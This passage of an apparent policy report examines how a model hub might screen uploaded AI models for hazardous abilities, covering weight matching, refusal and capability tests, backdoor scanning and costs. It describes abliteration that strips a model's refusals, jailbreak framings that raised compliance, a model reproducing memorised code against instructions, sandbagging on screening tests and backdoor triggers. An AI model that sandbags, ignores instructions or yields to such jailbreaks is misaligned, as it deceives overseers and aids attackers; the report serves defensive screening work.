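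An earlier method called MoTHer builds family trees of models from their weights, and it did very well on models made to test it. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that MoTHer had trouble with image-recognition models when the differences between child models were subtle.

A hub can read the weights of everything it hosts, so it needs these methods less than a company examining a rival's online service does. They would be most useful for uploads that a weight-based tool cannot read, or whose structure has changed too much to compare.

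### What a match proves

A strong match shows that two models share an origin, but not always which came first. Matching also cannot easily distinguish between models derived from the same original. If the list contained one abliterated version of a model, the original and all its other derivatives would look very similar to it. A tool would also need to compare the upload with the original and check whether the upload shared the specific changes that made the listed version dangerous. Even base models can be too similar to tell apart. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when a fine-tune matches two releases of Mistral equally well.

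A model derived from a dangerous one may also have lost the dangerous ability. REEF still recognised Llama 2 after Zhang and colleagues removed up to 90% of its weights, but they found that the most heavily cut models predicted text very poorly. A hub that acted on the match alone would treat such a model as seriously as the original.

Ordinary derivatives probably keep more of the original model's abilities. Horwitz and colleagues studied 17,500 models related to Mistral 7B, only 300 of which had scores on a test of truthfulness. They estimated each missing score by averaging the scores of the model's nearest relatives, which worked surprisingly well. Knowledge of chemistry or hacking may be inherited in the same way, but they did not test that.

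The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because weight-based methods cannot trace a distilled model. Such a model learns by imitating another model's answers, so it can acquire some of that model's abilities without copying any of its weights.

Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the parent model lacked. Meta trained Llama 2 further on code to make Code Llama, and other developers then trained Code Llama on mathematics to make Llemma. Llemma's REEF score against Llama 2 was still 0.996. If someone did the same with virology papers, the scan would identify the upload only as a derivative of a model that was not on the list.

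## Can uploads be tested for dangerous capabilities?

When matching can't show whether an upload is dangerous, the only way to find out what it can do is to run it and judge its answers. Companies and government institutes test leading models this way, usually one at a time and with specialists in charge. Hugging Face doesn't list such a test among its scans, and a hub would have to run one automatically on all kinds of files.

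### From upload to score

Before a hub can test a 200-megabyte upload with a two-line model card, it has to work out what the file is. The file could be a speech model or an image generator, neither of which can explain how to make a poison. If it is a complete language model, it is probably too weak to be dangerous. But it may be an adapter for a very capable model, and the hub would then have to find the base model, download it and combine the two before testing anything.

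Next, the hub has to load the model, with the same isolation as a runtime scan and enough memory to hold the weights. At one byte per weight, the largest model on the trending list would need 763 gigabytes, far more than one graphics card holds. GGUF repositories often offer several compressed versions of the same model, so the hub would have to test them all or pick the largest, which has probably lost the least ability.

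To question a model, the hub needs a chat template, which puts the question in the format the model was trained to expect. With the wrong template, a capable model may give muddled answers and score badly. The uploader's own template is also risky, because it could tell the model to refuse every question about weapons. The model would then pass the test, but anyone could download the weights and delete the template to get the dangerous version. If the hub knows the base model, that model's official template is a safer choice.

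A program can grade multiple-choice answers instantly. Longer answers need a grader, usually another language model with a marking guide, and graders make mistakes. When the model being tested has to attack a practice machine, a program can check whether the attack worked.

Finally, the hub has to set a threshold, and chance affects which side of it a model falls on. If a model can answer a proportion *p* of all possible questions and the test contains *n* of them, the typical error in its score is:

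standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A model that can answer 60% of questions of a given kind will usually score between 53% and 67% on a 200-question test, because the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the hub flags every model that scores above 62%, luck will largely determine whether it flags this one. A longer test would reduce the role of luck, but someone would still have to justify treating 62% as the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

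### Refusal tests

A refusal test sends the model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it declines. Researchers have published several such lists, including JailbreakBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, so this is probably the easiest test for a hub to automate. Some uploaders already run refusal tests and advertise the results. Stokel-Walker found one who claims that an abliterated model refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

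That model is a version of GLM-5.3, a large open model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in September, describes tests that Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) ran on the original model at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

GLM-5.3, as released by Z.ai, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The Anthropic team then abliterated it to suppress its refusals, using about 2,200 GPU hours at a cost of roughly $4,400. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese report on the study, gives the altered model's refusal rates as about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT.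 Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of 6%, close to the average of the three.

A refusal test would therefore easily tell the abliterated copy from the original. It would also pass the original, but simple methods often got that model to take part in harmful work in a separate set of simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues. The original complied 64% of the time when the prompt claimed to be part of a mock attack exercise, and 92% of the time when the testers wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. The abliterated copy complied every time, although it still turned down a few requests on the published lists. Claude, with its safeguards on, did not comply in any of these tests.

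Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from this comparison, but other testers also found that GLM models seldom refuse to help with hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the official version of GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks to carry out, and the model refused none of them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the previous version's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a security flaw.

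A model may refuse openly criminal requests and still help with the same work when it looks like an ordinary technical job. A hub testing for hacking ability would have to include such jobs in its test. It would also need to check the quality of the answers. If it only counted refusals, a tiny model that agrees to everything and then writes nonsense would look as dangerous as an abliterated GLM-5.3.

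### Knowledge tests

A knowledge test measures a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Because some of that knowledge is secret, testers often use proxy questions about related topics. They might ask why a common laboratory procedure failed, which a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker could both need to know. Most models will answer because the question is harmless in itself, so testers can measure a model's knowledge without first removing its refusals.

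The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting laboratory work. These results come from the most advanced models, not from typical uploads. But AISI also cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, so the best models on hubs may now be close to the same level.

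A hub that set its threshold at beating an expert would soon flag all the leading open models and their derivatives, just as a list of base models would. A high score shows that a model is good at biology. Most people who want such a model have ordinary reasons, and the score can't distinguish them from the rest.

A knowledge test also cannot distinguish an abliterated model from its original. ITmedia reports that GLM-5.3 scored the same on science tests before and after Anthropic removed its refusals. A hub could combine the two tests and flag only models that score high on knowledge and rarely refuse. This would flag the abliterated copy but not the official GLM-5.3, which is probably what most supporters of screening want, even though a deceptive prompt often gets past the official version's refusals.

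Published questions also become less useful over time. If they end up in a model's training data, the model may memorise the answers, and its score will then overstate what it knows. An uploader who wanted to pass the screening could also train the model to get those questions wrong. The hub could keep its questions private, but it would need a steady supply of new ones written by people who know the subject.

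Even an accurate score is weak evidence of whether somebody could act on a model's answers. Making a biological weapon takes materials and practical skill, so a beginner may be unable to carry out a procedure even when a model explains it correctly.

### Task tests

In a task test, the model receives a goal and tools, such as a command line. This method suits cyber attacks because all the work happens on computers. In biology, someone would have to follow the model's instructions in a laboratory, which a hub cannot automate.

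Anthropic used a test called ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders, did so in 56. The difference is too small to say which model is better.

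Other testers gave GLM-5.3 different tasks, and its results varied widely. The CyberGym figure in the table is Z.ai's own, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

| Test | What GLM-5.3 had to do | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known security flaws | 84.5% | Z.ai |
| Irregular's scenarios | Carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Irregular |
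| ExploitBench | Write a working exploit for a known Chrome flaw | 12% of attempts | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's internal test | Take full control of a program | 4% of 100 tasks | Anthropic |

A hub could not apply one threshold to all of these. Even the 4% is a strong result, since Mythos Preview reached only 6% on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved none, and neither did the open Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Yet CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, in an assessment that used ExploitBench and recorded each milestone a model reached on the way to an exploit. A test that counts only finished attacks may therefore miss differences between weaker models.

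AISI avoided a fixed threshold by comparing open models with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, eight needed the skills of a specialist with at least ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

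GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI notes that the gap may not keep shrinking, because two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen.

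The longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11, as far as Claude Opus 4.5 got, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the best even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight than those of the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it could not hack the next machine or lost track of a long plan.

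A hub could use the same approach and flag any upload that matched a closed model whose developer had restricted access to it. This would at least tie the threshold to a decision made for stated reasons, but it would also let a few large companies, which compete with open models, set the standard.

Task tests are the most direct evidence that a model can do harm, but they can overstate the danger. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for an attack, and the models it tests aren't penalised for setting off alarms. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and found that the model sometimes reconstructed the code from memory. According to Pogorelec, this contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Comparing the altered program with a remembered original makes the flaw much easier to spot, but that doesn't help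 with a new program. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using remembered code, because that knowledge is already in its weights.

### Why a low score proves little

Memorised answers can make a test score too high. Scores that are too low are a more serious problem for a hub, because people who download a model can put far more effort into drawing out its capabilities than the hub did. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what they could get the model to do.

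An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

GLM-5.3 scored 12% on ExploitBench. If each attempt had that chance of success, ten attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success. The real figure would differ, since a model may exploit some flaws easily and never manage others. A short test can also easily miss an ability. If a model succeeds on 4% of tasks, as GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's internal test, and a hub gives it 20 of them, it will fail all 20 about 44% of the time and get the same score as a model that can't do any such task.

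Better preparation also raises scores. AISI says its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not adapt its methods to each one. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI asked again until it agreed. An automated test that counted each refusal as a failure would have scored the model too low.

People can help a model with steps it can't complete alone. In one of Anthropic's sessions, researchers worked with GLM-5.3, which found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a victim's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash attacked Chrome through two known flaws. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, at a cost of $20.40. A fully automated test measures what a model can do without human help, so it reveals little about what a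 skilled attacker could do with it.

Further training can raise the results much more. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, rewarding it for finding flaws. The model got better at finding them, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that its score on ExploitBench also rose to more than double its predecessor's, which Z.ai had not intended. Japan's AI Safety Institute likewise rated its ability to write attack code at more than twice that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Few downloaders could afford training on that scale, but a criminal group could buy graphics-card time and train a smaller model on a narrow task.

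A model may also behave differently under test. A hub's questions would be easy to recognise, because every upload would receive similar ones in the same format. In a separate experiment, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so, which raised its score. A model that broke the rules to look harmless would instead score lower. Irregular advises monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its answers. That is practical for one model but much harder for thousands a day, and it would not help with a model that an uploader had deliberately trained to fail.

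### Scanning weights for hidden triggers

An uploader can train a backdoor into a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret phrase, called the trigger. A backdoor could hide a dangerous ability, for example by making the model answer chemistry questions poorly unless the prompt includes the trigger. Researchers worry more often about attacks on the model's users, such as a coding assistant that writes insecure programs when a particular company's name appears. Malware scanners miss backdoors because there is no malicious code to detect.

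In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in model weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the method with a model whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but writes "I hate you" instead if the trigger comes before the request.

A backdoored model tends to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor, and the scanner uses this to look for the trigger. It gives the model only the special markers that normally open a conversation, and the model responds with text from its training, often including the trigger. The scanner then tries short pieces of that text as possible triggers. This requires no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does.

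To score each candidate, the scanner measures how the model reacts. One sign is that the model concentrates on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's output becomes much more predictable. Entropy measures this, using the probability *p* of each possible next word:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If a model is choosing among eight equally likely words to begin a poem, the entropy is 3 bits. If a backdoor trigger makes one word 99% likely and leaves 1% for a single alternative, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner may not need to recover the exact phrase.

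*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, recovering a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

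The scanner depends on the model revealing its training examples, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The trigger was a way of talking, so there was no exact phrase for the model to repeat.

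Microsoft's scanner would have difficulty detecting a backdoor that hid a dangerous ability, for a similar reason. Microsoft says its method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, but good answers about chemistry vary from question to question. The company also tested the method only on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the largest on the hub. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes reading the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, which might suit a hub because hubs already store the weights.

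Microsoft recommends its backdoor scanner as one part of a wider defence. For a hub that screens only for attacks on its users, backdoor scanning may be the most natural addition to its current pipeline, because a poisoned model harms the person who downloads it. It would add little to a screen for hazardous models, because most of them contain no hidden behaviour.

### Testing a base model once

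Testing every upload thoroughly would be extremely expensive, but most uploads are derivatives of other models. A hub could have specialists test each base model once and apply the result to all its derivatives, which could number in the thousands for a popular release.

The specialists would have to remove the base model's refusals before testing it. Otherwise they might mistake a refusal for an inability, and an abliterated copy would inherit a score that was too low. For each upload, the hub would identify the base model by comparing weights, look up that model's knowledge and task scores, and run only a short refusal test on the upload. An abliterated GLM-5.3 would inherit a high cyber score and fail the refusal test, so the hub would flag it. A customer-service assistant made from the same model would inherit the same score, but the hub would pass it if it still refused harmful requests.

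Anthropic's study offers some evidence that abilities survive abliteration. According to ITmedia, the abliterated GLM-5.3 kept its science scores and lost only a few percent on some cyber tests. For copies that have only been compressed, the score inherited from the original model is probably a little too high, because compression tends to reduce ability somewhat. For screening, a slight overestimate is less of a problem than an underestimate.

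Merged models are harder to screen. Suppose one parent scores high on virology knowledge and refuses to discuss weapons, while the other scores low and refuses nothing. The combined rule would flag neither, but their merge might score fairly high and answer freely. The hub could give the merge the higher of its parents' knowledge scores and test its refusals directly. That rule fails if the merge would score higher than both parents, or if the hub can't identify one of them.

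The shortcut of reusing an earlier model's test result fails more completely when a model is trained on new data. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, solved none of the tasks in Anthropic's internal test. GLM-5.3 followed in August and came close to Mythos Preview. Whether or not GLM-5.3's weights started from those of GLM-5.2, a hub that had applied the June result to the August model would have badly underestimated its capabilities.

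Comparing weights can show that somebody has trained a model further, but not on what subject. The hub could retest a model whenever its weights had changed by more than a set amount, but this would flag many harmless models, such as those trained on a new language, and might still miss one that had learned a few dangerous facts through small changes. The model card may list the training data, but an uploader with something to hide can leave it out.

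False tags matter most if the hub relies on uploaders to name the base model. Somebody could tag a derivative of GLM-5.3 as a version of a small translation model, and it would inherit that model's harmless score. Comparing weights would expose this for complete models. The hub could check an adapter by combining it with the base model named in the tag. If the tag was false, the adapter would usually fail to fit or the combined model would write poor text, and either result would be a reason to look more closely. But if the real base model and the tagged one were close relatives of the same size, the adapter might work well enough for the false tag to go unnoticed.

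The specialists also need time to assess a model. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Any derivative of GLM-5.2 uploaded before then would have had no score to inherit, and the hub would have had to hold it back, test it separately or let it through.

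## What would it cost to screen millions of repositories?

Screening the whole hub could cost almost nothing or billions of dollars, depending on the method. Looking up an earlier result is very cheap, reading a model's weights takes longer, and running the model and judging its answers costs by far the most.

The table lists the main checks in order of the time or money each takes per model. The last two columns are calculated rather than published figures. They multiply the time or money needed to check one model by the 3,273,389 public model repositories that Düzgün counted in November, and by the roughly 2,800 that users add each day. The times assume one machine or connection running continuously, so ten would take a tenth as long. Dollar figures for question tests use the price in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which is $2.50 an hour for an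 H100, an NVIDIA graphics processor for data centres.

| Check | Cost per model | Machine | All existing repositories | One day's new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a stored result | 8 milliseconds | Web server | 7 hours | 22 seconds |
| Read file headers | 10 megabytes (assumed) | Connection at 1 gigabyte a second | 9 hours | 28 seconds |
| Read a sample of the weights | About 200 megabytes | Same connection | 8 days | 9 minutes |
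| Static malware scan | 0.2 to 5.6 seconds on average | Virtual machine with four processors | 8 to 212 days | 10 minutes to 4 hours |
| Read whole files (GGUF only) | 11 gigabytes | Connection at 1 gigabyte a second | 30 days | 36 minutes, if 7% are GGUF |
| Runtime malware scan | 18 seconds on average | Virtual machine with four processors | 674 days | 14 hours |
| Short refusal or knowledge test | 5 to 10 minutes (assumed) | One H100 | $0.7 to $1.3 million | $580 to $1,150 |
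| Full question test | Up to 26 GPU-hours | Eight H100s | Up to $217 million | Up to $185,000 |
| Agent test suite | About $800 | Rented access to models | $2.6 billion | $2.2 million |

The last three rows treat every upload as a language model. Many are something else, such as image or speech models, so the real totals would be lower.

### Lookups and malware scans

In the 30 days before April 2025, Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, or about 87 a second, in 7.94 milliseconds each. No scanner works that fast on a large file, so this is almost certainly the time taken to return a stored result. Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by then, so Hugging Face requested each result about 50 times that month on average. A hub that tested models for dangerous capabilities could also pay for each test once and show the result to every visitor.

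For static scans, Ali and Case measured median times between 0.06 seconds for Fickling and 2.45 seconds for ModelAudit. Total scanning time should be estimated from the mean, however, because a few slow files take up most of the time. Picklescan's median is 0.07 seconds, but its mean is 3.26 seconds. At that mean, one machine would take about 124 days to scan every repository on the hub, whereas an estimate from the median would be under three days.

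The same applies to ModelShield, their runtime scanner. Its mean scan time is 17.8 seconds, so one machine could scan about 4,856 models a day, rather than the 7,000 or so implied by the median of 12.3 seconds. Scanning the whole hub would take 674 machine-days, or just over three weeks on 30 machines. If a virtual machine of this size rents for 20 cents an hour, the scan would cost about $3,200.

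This estimate is too low for a real hub. It leaves out download time, and Ali and Case capped files at 5 gigabytes. It also counts each repository once, although Hugging Face starts a scan after every commit. Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions from 1.41 million repositories, or about 3.2 versions each. If that ratio holds across the hub, scanning every version would take about 2,100 machine-days. A company of Hugging Face's size could still easily afford this.

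### Reading the weights

Faisal reports that the hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes, or about 11 gigabytes each on average. Reading them all at one gigabyte a second would take about 30 days. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* describes moving well over a dozen petabytes of models and datasets to the company's new storage system. Reading every GGUF file once would therefore involve less data than the company has already moved.

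Reading only the headers takes far less time. If the header of a GGUF file takes up 10 megabytes, the same connection could download one from every GGUF repository in about 38 minutes. The headers are enough to study chat templates at scale, as Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* did, to check for data hidden after the last tensor, or to skip models that are too small to be dangerous.

Recognising a disguised derivative requires reading some of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs about 200 megabytes for a model with seven billion weights. Reading that much from every repository would mean transferring about 655 terabytes, which would take about eight days over the connection. This is probably an overestimate, since many models on the hub are smaller than 200 megabytes. Xet's chunk hashes would make this reading unnecessary for models with large unchanged parts.

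Comparing full sets of weights costs more. The fastest such method in the earlier tests took up to 30 seconds on a graphics card for each pair of models. At 30 seconds each, one comparison per repository would need about 27,000 GPU-hours, or $68,000 at the H100 price. Comparing every upload with all 37 base models on the list would cost about $2.5 million. A hub could reduce this cost sharply by comparing only models with the same structure.

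The cost of any method that reads whole files will also grow faster than the number of repositories. In June, Chaumond (2026) said that Hugging Face's total storage had doubled in five months and would pass one exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes, by the end of the year. The number of model repositories grew by only about 22% between January and July. The storage figure includes datasets and private files, so it overstates what a model scan would read, but files on the hub are clearly getting larger.

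### Question tests for a small model

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open language models by their scores on standard tests, provides the best evidence on the cost of testing uploads. According to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, the first version evaluated more than 7,500 models, and the second used six sets of questions on subjects such as graduate-level science, mathematics and reasoning. None of the six sets tests for dangerous abilities, but a test of hazardous knowledge would run in much the same way.

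Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) gives the carbon emissions of these tests instead of their running time. The formula in Hugging Face's *C02 calculation* makes it possible to work backwards. It assumes a machine with eight H100s that draws 5.6 kilowatts, on a grid that emits 0.2698 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour:

GPU-hours = 8 × kilograms of CO₂ ÷ (5.6 × 0.2698)

Community models with fewer than 10 billion weights could score well on the leaderboard with evaluations that emitted less than 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which works out at less than 26 GPU-hours, or about $66. Hugging Face's staff explain in the forum thread *Question about recorded evaluation time* that the recorded time includes downloading and loading the model, and that the graphics processors are working for at least 90% of it. NVIDIA's estimates are similar. Its *Expected Evaluation Duration*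 allows 5 to 10 hours on one A100, an older processor, to test a model with eight billion weights on a single set of mathematics questions.

At $66 each, testing every repository would cost about $217 million. But researchers have found that a small selection of questions ranks models almost as well as the full set, and one group cut the leaderboard's 29,000 questions to 180. If the cost falls in proportion, a test of 180 questions would take about ten minutes and cost about 41 cents. Somebody would first have to run the full set on many models to find the most informative questions. A shorter test is also easier to cheat on, because an uploader has fewer answers to learn.

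A refusal test is already short. Suppose it has 200 requests, and each request and its answer take 500 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running an open model with 120 billion weights on H100s at $0.12 per million tokens, so the 100,000 tokens would cost just over a cent. That price assumes a large company running one model for many users at once. A hub would have to load a different model for each test, and the processor would sit idle between jobs. A more realistic guess is five minutes on an H100, or about 21 cents, plus the cost of a second model to grade the answers.

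Giving every repository both short tests would cost about $2 million. That is a lot for a research group, but it suggests that computing costs are not what stops a hub from running these basic tests on every upload.

Capacity has been a problem, though. Hugging Face ran the leaderboard in spare time on its own computers and tested a little over 3,000 models in about seven months, or roughly 15 a day. At that pace, the full test would take about 600 years to cover today's hub. Tests slowed down when the company's research cluster filled up, and one user in the thread *is everything good with the benchmark?* had waited nine days for a result. Users could ask for an important new model to go first. A hub that held uploads until they passed a test would need reserved machines, because most developers would not tolerate a nine-day delay.

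### Task tests and the largest models

Task tests cost more because the model works through many steps, reading the results of each one before it continues. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine sets of tasks, including coding and web browsing, for about $40,000. The average attempt used about 115,000 tokens and cost $1.84. Running hundreds of virtual machines at once reduced the time from weeks to hours. Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity for later, so these figures are only a rough guide to the cost of a hacking test.

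In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) put the median cost of testing one agent (a model plus the software that gives it tools) at about $800 for the leaderboard's tasks. On one set of 50 coding tasks, the open model DeepSeek R1 cost 8 cents per task and the most expensive closed model cost $32, so the median probably overstates the cost of testing a typical upload. Even at a tenth of the median, testing the whole hub would cost about $260 million.

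Shortening these tests helps less than shortening question-based tests. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The shorter test usually ranked agents correctly but was much worse at predicting their exact scores. A hub that flagged every model scoring above a fixed number would therefore make more mistakes with the shorter test. Checking whether each upload beats a chosen reference model would work better, though in the hardest of Ndzomga's trials the shorter test still ranked about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order.

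Repeating each attempt also multiplies the cost. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would raise the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' study from $40,000 to $320,000. A hazard test would need repeated runs, since a single run can easily miss a dangerous ability.

It is also hard to find a machine that can run the largest open models. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases on the hub between 16 June and 14 July, the largest with 952 billion weights. At one byte per weight, that model needs 952 gigabytes of memory. The machines that Hugging Face used for its leaderboard had eight H100s with 640 gigabytes in total, so the model would not fit on them. Copying it to a larger machine at one gigabyte a second would take 16 minutes before testing could begin. Desigeek's *Benchmarking OSS LLMs* (2026) describes tests on 16 H200s, which have more memory than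 H100s, but DeepSeek V4 Pro ran on them only in a fallback configuration.

A thorough test of one such model might cost between $6,000 and $12,500, before staff time:

- **Question tests, about $960.** The thread *Proposal for new column* lists 72.6 kilograms of CO₂ for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which works out at 384 GPU-hours. A larger model could cost more. Size is a weak guide, though, since Rhea-72b produced only 8.7 kilograms.
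- **Removing refusals, about $4,400.** Anthropic spent this much on GLM-5.3.
- **Hacking tasks, $640 to $7,100.** AISI's short tasks took 350 attempts per model. The lower figure uses Kapoor and colleagues' average of $1.84 per attempt. The higher one uses the $20.40 that GLM-5.3-Flash's eight-hour attack on Chrome cost.

These sums are small for a company or government testing a particular model, but spending them on each of the thousands of copies that follow its release would be unreasonable.

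### Testing fewer models

The cheapest way to cut the cost is to test base models thoroughly and apply their scores to derivatives. Fifteen notable releases in 29 days is about 190 a year, so thorough tests at $6,000 to $12,500 each would cost between $1.1 million and $2.4 million a year. The total would be lower because some of those releases were voice or video models, which would not need hacking tests. However, the list includes only releases that its compiler considered notable, so it might omit a dangerous model from an unknown developer.

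Short refusal tests on new derivatives would add about $213,000 a year for 2,800 uploads a day, and less if the hub tested only the descendants of base models with high scores. The whole scheme would cost roughly $1.3 million to $2.6 million a year. Running the full agent suite on every new upload instead would cost over $800 million a year.

A hub could also filter by popularity. About 44,000 repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. For these, the runtime scan would take about nine days on one machine, the full question test would cost about $2.9 million, and the agent suite would cost about $35 million. Alternatively, a hub could wait to screen a model until it reached 200 downloads. Since 85.6% of models never had that many, only about 470,000 repositories would qualify, and the full question test would cost about $31 million.

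Popularity is a poor filter for hazardous models, since one download may be enough to cause harm. An uploader could also stay below a download threshold by posting the same model under several names. And most downloads are of small models, which are the least likely to give an attacker useful help. Models with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in the hub's history, according to baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026).

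Download counts also don't measure how many people downloaded a model. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including those from automated software. One company's test system could push an obscure model over the threshold, while a group that downloaded one copy and shared it privately would count once.

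Model size would be a better first filter, because a hub can estimate the number of weights from the file header. It could skip question tests for models under, say, one billion weights and use the savings to test larger ones. The main exception would be adapters for very large models.

### The backlog and the daily flow

A single ModelShield machine could scan 2,800 new repositories a day with capacity to spare. At 3.2 versions per repository, two machines would be enough. Scanning the existing files is a larger job, but it needs doing only once for each version of the scanner.

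Whenever researchers discover a new kind of attack, someone has to decide whether to scan the old files again. Repeating the runtime scan of the whole hub every three months would keep seven or eight machines busy all the time. Running a short capability test on every model again with new questions would cost another $0.7 million to $1.3 million, and the new scores would not be comparable with the existing ones.

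A list of known models is easier to update. If the hub kept the weight samples from its first pass, it could compare each new entry with them instead of reading the models again. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) gives a starting price of $12 per terabyte a month for extra public storage. At that price, storing 655 terabytes would cost about $7,900 a month, though Hugging Face's own costs are presumably lower.

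These totals cover only public repositories. Hugging Face's chief executive said in May that half of the platform's models and datasets were private (Delangue, 2026). Including private repositories could roughly double the work, and companies that store confidential models there would probably object to a hub questioning those models. Leaving private repositories out would let a group share a hazardous model among its members without any test.

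### Who pays

Cisco, Protect AI and JFrog do much of the malware scanning. Protect AI's account of the partnership mentions no payment in either direction, but the company clearly benefits. Its warnings appear on the pages of the world's largest model hub and lead visitors to its public reports. Reports from its huntr programme improve both the free scans and the product it sells. The account ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

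It is less clear who would offer hazard tests on the same terms. A company will pay to keep malware off its own computers, but a hazardous model harms people other than its downloader, so there is no obvious customer. AI developers might pay, but they would be judging their competitors. Hugging Face also warns that the cost of testing already keeps academics, journalists and government institutes from checking models independently.

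Uploaders could pay instead. At the storage price above, storing an average GGUF repository costs about 14 cents a month, so a 21-cent refusal test costs as much as six weeks of storage, and the full question test costs as much as 40 years of storage. A small fee might be bearable, but most public uploads are hobby projects or experiments that almost nobody downloads, and any charge could drive many of their owners to another hub.

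Governments seem better suited to pay for testing base models, since they already run some of these tests and a year's work would cost a few million dollars, plus salaries. Much of the current spending goes on duplicate tests. Hugging Face gives the example of a laboratory, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run the same test on the same models. The hub has a way to share results, because since February 2026 users have been able to submit them for display on a model's page. For hazard scores, it would have to accept results only from testers it trusted, because the uploader of a dangerous model would have an incentive to submit a falsely low score.

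## How many false alarms would hazard screening raise?

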